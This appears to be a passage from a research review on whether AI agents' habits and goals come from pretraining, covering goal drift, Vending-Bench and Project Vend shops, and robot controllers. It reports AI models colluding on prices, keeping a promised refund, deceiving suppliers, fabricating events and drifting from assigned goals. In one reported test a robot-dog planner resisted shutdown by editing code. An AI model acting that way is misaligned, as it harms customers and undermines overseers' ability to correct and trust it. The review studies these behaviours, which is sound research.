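Some personas carried over from one game to another better than others. To measure this, the researchers compared each persona with the average agent in the same game on 16 features of behaviour, then correlated those differences between games. A correlation of 1 would mean the persona changed behaviour in the same way in every game.

One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The researchers rewrote it as someone who values "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which describes a similar learner but doesn't name anything the agent can do. In GPT-4o, the persona's consistency score fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

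The change was smaller than the percentage suggests, because the score started low and came mostly from one pair of games. The rewrite is also much harder to read. A second persona's score fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after similar treatment, but it had been about zero in the main experiment with GPT-4o, so that result is hard to interpret. Even so, Wang and colleagues' explanation is reasonable. "Conversation" corresponds to a menu option in every game, whereas with an abstract trait the model has to work out what such a person would do, and the story can influence its answer.

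### Did the habits come from pretraining?

Wang and colleagues call these habits *narrative priors* and attribute them to pretraining text, in which medicine goes with consultation, IT with documentation and crime with forensic tests. They have some support for this, since the three models share the pattern and it does not depend on the names of the actions. When they replaced the names with codes such as ACTION_BETA, GPT-4o's share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%.

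They also built a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, and predicted that it would produce more talking than the average of the first three, because cooking is a sociable subject. The prediction was correct (21% against 18%), but a guess about the direction alone would be right about half the time.

However, they did not vary the pretraining text, and developers had already post-trained all three models. Several other things could produce the same pattern.

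The games may differ in where the useful information is. If the IT game's logs contain more of the answer than its characters do, a good investigator would read the logs, and reading was associated with success in that game. The number of characters differs too little to explain why agents talked so much less in the IT game, which has five characters while the other two games have seven. "Testing" also covers different activities, such as running diagnostics in one game and checking alibis in another.

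The agent's role also changes with the story. A tenth-grade student has more reason to ask adults for help than a support engineer. Someone who holds the persona view could say that "student" and "engineer" are characters too, so the experiment partly compares a job with a learning style, and the job has more influence.

The behaviour could also come from post-training. A model that has practised fixing software will have read many logs and error messages, and it might also read them in any story about computers. Running the games on base models would help to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Swapping the fine-tuning data, as Itzhak and colleagues did in studying cognitive biases, would also help.

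Even if the pattern comes from pretraining, it may reflect knowledge rather than habit. Logs often show what caused an IT fault, so an agent that reads them first may be acting on a true belief. To test this, researchers could tell the agent that the islanders know nothing about the outbreak. If it was asking them because it believed they could help, and not out of habit, it should stop.

The models presumably learned what a disease investigation looks like from text, so pretraining probably contributes something. But the experiment is much better evidence that the story changes an agent's manner than that pretraining is the source of the change.

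### Pressing the same button

Other habits seem to appear without a story. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a game with a row of coloured buttons and 50 presses. Each button gives a different average reward, with random variation, so a player has to try the buttons before settling on one. The goal stated in the prompt is to get the highest total reward.

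A well-known strategy, called upper confidence bound, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its standard form, the score after t presses is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, the player has pressed green ten times for an average of 0.5 and red once for 0.3. Green scores 0.5 + 0.77 = 1.27, and red scores 0.3 + 2.45 = 2.75. The strategy presses red, because one press says little about what red usually pays.

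The models would have pressed green more often. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only four on average, and the two larger models tried 6.5. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. Schmied and colleagues call this *greediness*, meaning that the model settles on the best of the few options it has tried.

Ignorance of the strategy can't fully explain it, because the largest model often worked out the right button and then pressed another. When the researchers told this model, which has 27 billion parameters, to calculate the scores before choosing, it identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

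The researchers also filled the game's record with up to 100 repeated presses of one button. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, then chose the most frequently pressed button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time.

Schmied and colleagues describe this copying as an artifact of pretraining, because agents trained purely by imitation show a similar bias. They didn't compare models with different pretraining, but the idea makes sense. After forty lines that end in "blue", the most likely next line also ends in "blue", and a good text predictor has to learn that. Greediness has no equally obvious source in text, and it remained in the largest model, which had mostly stopped copying.

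RL reduced both habits in the smallest model but removed neither. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. When the record contained ten repetitions or fewer, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still copied heavily when there were many repetitions.

Part of the reason may be that RL can only reward what a model tries. When the researchers added a bonus for pressing an untried button, the model tried about 70% of the buttons, compared with 50% after ordinary RL. Supervised fine-tuning on games played by the upper-confidence-bound strategy did better still, bringing the model's results close to the strategy's own. So the habits weren't especially hard to change, at least in a small model and a simple game. They also weren't goals, because the prompt set the goal and the habits made it harder to achieve.

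### Drifting from the assigned goal

Copying could matter more in a long job because the record of the agent's own actions keeps growing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profits. The agent then received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change.

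The drift score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the share of money invested in line with the goal falls below its level in a run without pressure. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to make money. A more forceful prompt reduced drift in every case.

The agents drifted both towards and away from profit, so they were not just reverting to an inherited preference for it. They drifted further away from profit than towards it, but Arike and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a preference for the environment or merely more persuasive emails. The researchers found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for instance by saying that higher returns would help pensioners. Developers try to instil these traits in post-training,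 so this weakness probably comes more from post-training than from pretraining.

In another version, the prompt told the agent to pursue profits first and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept investing new money correctly even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell all of its old stocks.

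Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the agent's record. When they replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores fell well below their original level, so the length of the text was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They see this as a sign that agents copy patterns in their own record, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies gibberish also can't place orders, which counts as drift even though the agent hasn't adopted the rival goal.

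Newer models are better at keeping to their assigned goals, but some fail when they take over from a model that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure in any of the newer models they tested. They then had those models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

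Some of this may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told explicitly in the prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already held. But in another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt partway through and left the record of the agent's earlier actions in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. Their past actions outweighed the current instruction, as one would expect if they were continuing a pattern.

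Otherwise, the instruction strongly influenced what agents did, even when the goal was unattractive. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the agents to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models still sorted patients mainly by insurance. They probably did not learn that priority from how people write about good doctors.

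Coding agents seem to drift more easily toward some values than others. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Copying alone wouldn't produce that asymmetry, so the models probably already favored those values. That preference could have come from pretraining text, but it could also have come from post-training, where developers have good reason to teach secure coding.

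### Running a shop

Backlund and Petersson tested agents on a longer and more open task. In their simulation, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and orders stock by email. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. However, every model had some runs that failed.

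Claude, in its shortest run, treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the machine, and misread the rule for bankruptcy. It sent an email headed "FINAL NOTICE: Business Closure Due to System Failure". When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when the agent's memory filled up.

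The escalation resembles a familiar kind of story, in which ignored complaints lead to final notices and then to the authorities. It doesn't follow from an instruction to run a vending machine. Each alarmed email also became part of the text the model was continuing. An inherited habit is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it, for example by removing the first alarmed email and restarting the run.

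Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The system prompt, which the programmer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, made Claude the owner of a vending machine and told it to "generate profits". But Claude passed up profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave one away, and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After agreeing to end the discounts, it brought them back within days.

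The day before the agent promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer, it invented a conversation with a restocking worker named Sarah. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the family in *The Simpsons*. When employees pointed out that it could not wear clothes, it sent alarmed emails to the company's security team. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

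The cartoon address and the blazer almost certainly came from training text, not from the request for profits. The setup had misled the agent in small ways, such as by calling its Slack messages email, but Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode.

Post-training is a more likely explanation for the discounts. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. In the project's second phase, newer models with better tools ran the shop more profitably but were still eager to please. Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, yet the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The executive used the same underlying model, so the stricter job title only partly changed how it behaved.

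The two agents sometimes talked all night, and their business messages turned into declarations of "eternal transcendence". Each matched the other's enthusiasm, which looks like another case of a pattern reinforcing itself. Firmer prompts eventually reduced both the rambling and the discounts.

Claude Opus 4.6 went to the opposite extreme. It colluded with other sellers, agreeing with one rival to charge $3 for bottled water. It also promised a customer a refund, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it finished a simulated year with $8,017. According to Radio Royal, the model's instructions were to do whatever it took.

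The profit motive here clearly came from the prompt. The wording also gave the agent some licence to behave badly, and a model that suspected it was in a simulation might have treated the task as a game. But the prompt doesn't explain everything, because other models behaved differently on the same benchmark. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than its predecessors. Its successor, Fable 5, went back to deceiving suppliers, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that it was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might break American antitrust law but later moved towards fixing prices.

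These differences must come largely from the models, and the instruction brings out a disposition to collude. But this doesn't show that the disposition comes from pretraining. All the models probably learned what a cartel is, since any large collection of text would teach them that. One Claude model gave away its stock when told to make a profit and another cheated its customers, which suggests that differences in post-training and in the wording of the prompt affected their behavior more than pretraining text about shopkeepers did.

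## What robot controllers keep from language pretraining

Robot controllers built on pretrained models are a hard test of whether tendencies learned from text persist, because they act by moving an arm rather than by writing, as the vending-machine agents did when they emailed suppliers or set prices. Marks and colleagues expect characters to explain less of a model's behavior when training offers no obvious human character to adapt, and training on motor commands seems to be such a case.

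### Reusing language models on data without words

Researchers first studied this kind of transfer by giving language models data that contained no language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained only the input and output layers and some small adjustments for position and scale, which in one case came to 0.086% of the network. On seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, classifying photographs and predicting how proteins fold, the frozen model did about as well as fully trained networks.

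They also froze networks with other histories. The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks.

| Pretraining before freezing | Recalling bits | Classifying photographs | Predicting protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Images | 100% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Recalling bits | 100% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| None (random weights) | 75.8% | 61.7% | 9.3% |

Even networks with random weights did fairly well, so much of the performance came from the network's design. Text pretraining improved it further, and helped most with proteins. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because proteins, like sentences, consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. That would be a very abstract transfer of ability.

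Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, moved closer to agents. In offline RL, a network learns from recordings of behaviour without trying anything itself. They used a method called Decision Transformer, which treats a recording as a sequence to predict, much like text. Each step of the recording has a state, an action and the total reward still to come:

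Rₙ = rₙ + rₙ₊₁ + … + r_N

The network learns to predict each action from everything before it. After training, an operator enters a high value for future reward, and the network produces the kind of action that went with high rewards in the recordings.

Reid and colleagues pretrained a network on Wikipedia and then trained it on recordings of simulated bodies running, hopping and walking. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, it averaged 78.3, against 74.7 for the ordinary method without pretraining. GPT-2, trained on the same recordings, averaged 80.1. The network pretrained on Wikipedia took 43 minutes to train on one walking task, while the ordinary method took more than three hours. A model pretrained on the pixels of images averaged only 3.7, so the benefit seemed specific to language.

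*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether it was. The researchers replaced Wikipedia with strings of symbols from a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. They used 100 different symbols and set the chances at random. The strings have no meaning or author, describe no characters, and have nothing to do with walking.

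The average final score across 12 sets of recordings was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after pretraining on Wikipedia and 73.6 after pretraining on the meaningless strings. Pretraining on the strings also took 3% as much computation as pretraining on Wikipedia. Giving the chain that generated the strings a longer memory made it slightly more like language but didn't help. Pretraining on symbols drawn independently of one another worked at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia.

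This control suggests that practice at predicting almost any simple sequence leaves the weights in a better state for learning to predict another. That is enough to explain the gain, without supposing that the network learned from an encyclopedia what it is to pursue something and then applied this to walking. So faster learning or higher scores after text pretraining are not evidence that an agent inherited any aims from the text.

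The control shows that this improvement doesn't require meaningful text, but such text could still affect the networks in other ways that a walking score doesn't measure. Unlike modern robot controllers, these networks received no instructions in words, so whatever they had learned about people had little opportunity to affect their behavior.

### From pretrained backbone to movement

Developers call the pretrained network inside a vision-language-action model its *backbone*. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual stages after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model to imitate robot demonstrations, many of which come from people operating the robot remotely. Some then add preference training, which is harder than for a chatbot because trials on a physical robot are expensive and can break things.

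The backbone of the controller π0.5 began as Gemma 2B, a language model. Further training on pictures and text produced PaliGemma, and robot training then produced the controller. When it runs, the controller converts the camera images into hundreds of tokens and the instruction into perhaps a few dozen. The backbone processes these tokens together, and the output stage turns the result into movement.

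There are two common designs for the output stage. One divides possible movements into small steps and gives each step its own token, so that the model produces movements in the same way as it once produced words. The other adds an *action expert*, a second network that reads the backbone's internal state and produces smooth, continuous movements. Many action experts learn by a method called flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated movement a₁ and some random noise a₀, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

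aₜ = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

The action expert is given the mixture and learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. When controlling the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts, ending with a movement suited to the scene. Such a controller can go from instruction to action without generating any text, so a chatbot's habit of reasoning about a request has no natural place to appear.

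### Where robot training overwrites the backbone

Imitation training adjusts the weights to reproduce demonstrations, but it doesn't train the backbone to keep knowledge that the demonstrations don't use. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, call the result *catastrophic forgetting*. The controller does well on instructions it was trained on but loses the ability to follow new ones.

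They trace part of the problem to the data. A demonstration with 500 video frames supplies 500 pairs of image and movement but only one instruction. Training therefore gives the network far more information about images than about words.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the action expert makes this worse. The backbone is pretrained, but the action expert usually starts from random weights. It quickly learns to predict the movement from visual cues, and the training signals it sends back then damage the backbone's handling of language. Some developers, including π0.5's, block those signals. Others keep training the backbone on ordinary images and text alongside the robot data.

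Blocking the signals is not enough. *APT* tested controllers on instructions that named a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA and π0, which train the backbone and action expert together, never succeeded. π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time in each of four task groups. Its backbone presumably still represented the difference between a bowl and a bottle, but that difference had little effect on where the arm went.

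Their own method first trains the action expert on images and movements, with the backbone frozen, and then introduces instructions. The best version, which did let the signals through in the second stage, succeeded on 12% to 62% of the tasks with a changed object, depending on the group. The order of training can therefore determine how much of the backbone's knowledge reaches the movements. But recognising the object that a sentence refers to is an ability, so this success is not evidence about inherited dispositions.

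### Controllers that ignore their instructions

Some controllers do almost as well without instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller on images alone and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of controller with instructions.

They explain this with a result from information theory. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. Then

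I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much information the instruction and the movement share once the image is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. If every picture of a cabinet in the training data comes with the instruction to open it, the right side is zero, and using the words does not help the controller imitate the movements.

The same comparison on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, fits this explanation well.

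| LIBERO task group | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has one task. The Goal group has ten tasks in a single scene, such as putting a bowl on the stove or in a drawer. Picking one of the ten at random would be right 10% of the time, almost exactly the success rate of the controller without instructions.

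These results show that a controller could pass many tests without using words, but they don't show that a controller trained with words ignores them. To test that, researchers have to change the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO's scenes but asked for different tasks that were possible in them. π0.5 did the new task 13.2% of the time and the original task 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, did the new task 0.4% of the time and the original task 78.6% of the time.

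Lack of skill can't fully explain π0.5's failures on new instructions. In one group of tasks, the researchers removed the object used in the old task but kept the new instruction. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it had been able to do many of those tasks but was distracted by seeing the familiar object.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, changing the image while keeping the instruction the same. They trained a small controller on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the usual image, the controller moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases. With no image, it did so only 63% of the time, although the instruction alone specified the direction. With an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement, it did so 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

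This resembles the candle-shop agent that keeps sending counter-offers to a supplier who has stopped negotiating. In both cases, the agent repeats a practised response to a familiar situation instead of pursuing the outcome someone asked for. This is good evidence of habit, but the robot learned the habit from demonstrations, not from pretraining text.

The words do leave some trace. Fang and colleagues ran π0.5 alongside a controller that had no instruction and exaggerated the difference between their movements:

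movement = without instruction + ω × (with instruction − without instruction)

Setting ω above 1 gives the words more weight. This raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% without retraining, so the controller had been responding to the instruction, but too weakly. Most of these tests also used controllers fine-tuned on a small set of simulated scenes. Controllers trained on more varied data, with many tasks per scene, may depend much more on language.

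### Do refusals survive?

Many end-to-end controllers, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, can decline a request only by holding still or backing away, whereas a chatbot can decline in words. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) came closest to testing whether anything like a refusal remains after robot training.

Researchers tested whether the robot controller π0.5 would still carry out five kitchen tasks when given a harmful reason for them, such as moving cream cheese into a bowl to make a dog ill. Each reason had three versions, which hinted at the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it outright. A harmless reason of similar length served as a control. π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% of runs with a harmful one. Text agents behave quite differently depending on the context of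 a task, but the reason given made almost no difference to how often π0.5 completed one.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 19 of 20 runs when the instruction gave no reason for the task, but in none when a reason was added, whether harmful or harmless. It failed because its fine-tuning had never included instructions with an extra sentence. A test with only harmful reasons might have made the model look much safer, as if a refusal had survived fine-tuning.

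Karne and Balaji also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful instruction as more likely to be harmful than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before robot training, the probes scored 0.99 or higher on the backbones of both controllers. After robot training, the score for hinted harm had fallen by 0.20 in π0.5 and 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT, but the score for harm stated outright had fallen by only 0.03 and 0.14.

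The drop doesn't prove that the information was lost, since it may have moved to a form that a simple probe can't read. The probes may also have been picking up vocabulary rather than any grasp of harm, because a classifier that only counted words scored at least 0.97. It seems clear, though, that π0.5 still carried an easily readable sign of blunt harm, which is something like knowledge, but its movements showed no disposition to act on it.

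However, the experiment doesn't show that robot training removed a tendency to refuse, because Karne and Balaji did not test whether the backbones would have refused the same requests in text. The backbones may never have learned to refuse them.

A task can also be harmful because of the scene rather than the stated reason. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of safe and dangerous tasks in *HazardArena* that need the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. They fine-tuned four controllers only on the safe tasks. As the controllers got better at those, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The same pattern appeared when they ran π0 on a physical arm. The backbone may well have encoded the danger of putting a battery on a hot stove, but training on the movement didn't teach the controllers to avoid it.

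Developers can teach a robot to refuse through movement. Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the robot approaches the workspace and then returns to its resting position, and mixed these with safe demonstrations in equal parts. But when a safe task and a dangerous one looked or sounded alike, controllers trained this way relied on surface patterns, so they may have learned which scenes to back away from rather than what makes them dangerous.

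The effect of such training can also depend on how a task begins. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several controllers trained not to perform a task still finished it when they took over partway through, with the object already in the gripper. One prohibited task was placing a wine bottle on a rack. A person who understood the prohibition would put the bottle down somewhere else.

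### Visual and social biases

A controller's backbone also affects its perception. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had robot systems grasp objects in 141 colours. The systems did best with highly saturated colours, which the researchers take as a sign that the systems inherited preferences from their pretrained backbones.

The researchers measured colour bias by dividing the variation in success between colours by the average success rate. The end-to-end controller π0 scored 38%, while systems in which a general vision-language model planned the grasp scored between 107% and 139%. The difference could mean that robot training weakens the backbone's preferences. But π0 also succeeded more often, 54% of the time against 23% for some of the planners, and the same variation gives a score more than twice as high at the lower success rate. π0 had also trained on demonstrations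 of the task in which the researchers varied the object's shape and position but not its colour. Its remaining bias could come from those demonstrations rather than from the backbone, and comparing different backbones with the same robot training would help to separate the two sources.

Social biases are easy to find in vision-language models before robot training. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and Panat, 2025) measures how closely a vision-language encoder associates 220 photographs of faces with 150 phrases about jobs and other kinds of work, and reports strong links to gender. There seems to be no comparable study of an end-to-end controller before and after robot training. A controller that learned to hand tools to people might keep those associations and offer a screwdriver to a man rather than a woman, or faces might have no effect on its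 movements, just as the sick dog had no effect on π0.5's.

### Planners that still reason in text

Many robots instead use a language model as a planner. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a reasoning model makes plans and coordinates with people, while a separate vision-language-action model turns images and language into motor commands. The planner reads and writes text, so it can keep a chatbot's dispositions in much the same form. Evidence about planners therefore shouldn't count as evidence about end-to-end controllers, even when both are parts of one robot.

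Planners appear to keep some restraint. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also describes the planner stopping a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resuming work once the area is clear. Google ran these tests itself, and following rules about generated content is quite different from declining to move a stove knob.

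Planners can also keep harmful tendencies. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) tested language models that made decisions for robots and had access to personal details such as gender, nationality or religion. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Social associations in pretraining text are a plausible cause, but the models had also been through post-training, and the study compared finished models rather than the effects of different training texts.

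In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model served as the planner for a robot dog. It was instructed to patrol a room, using pictures from the dog's camera and sending movement commands. The room contained a large red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When a person pressed the button in view of the camera, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the relevant part of the robot's code. It resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

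Shutdown would have stopped the patrol, and editing the code was another way to continue it, so the behaviour has one mark of a goal. But as in the blackmail scenario, the model got its job from its instructions. It might have been protecting the patrol or itself.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* favours the first explanation for a similar case without a robot. Its researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in one of Palisade's earlier tests and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish its main task. When they told it that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. On the simulated dog, Palisade Research found that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance from 52 trials in 100 to 2. One sentence shouldn't be enough to overcome a strong drive for self-preservation. In the two remaining trials, the model could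 simply have failed to follow the instruction.

The dog's resistance also took place in text. The model read a situation, reasoned about it and edited a file, as a coding agent does without a body. The test shows that a planner's dispositions can have physical consequences, but not that they can carry over to a network that produces the movements directly. Equivalent resistance from an end-to-end controller would be something like making the robot step between the person and the button.

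There appears to be no published study that measures goals in end-to-end controllers. Researchers have counted completed tasks, touched objects and dangerous movements. They haven't tested whether a controller that is blocked from reaching an unrequested outcome in its usual way finds another, or compared the results for controllers whose backbones were pretrained on different text. It is therefore unknown whether such controllers inherit any goals from language pretraining. Their neglect of instructions gives some reason to doubt it, since if instructions hardly affect where an arm goes, goals learned from text are unlikely to affect it either. But that neglect comes partly from training data in which the image alone reveals the task, and developers are working to correct it.
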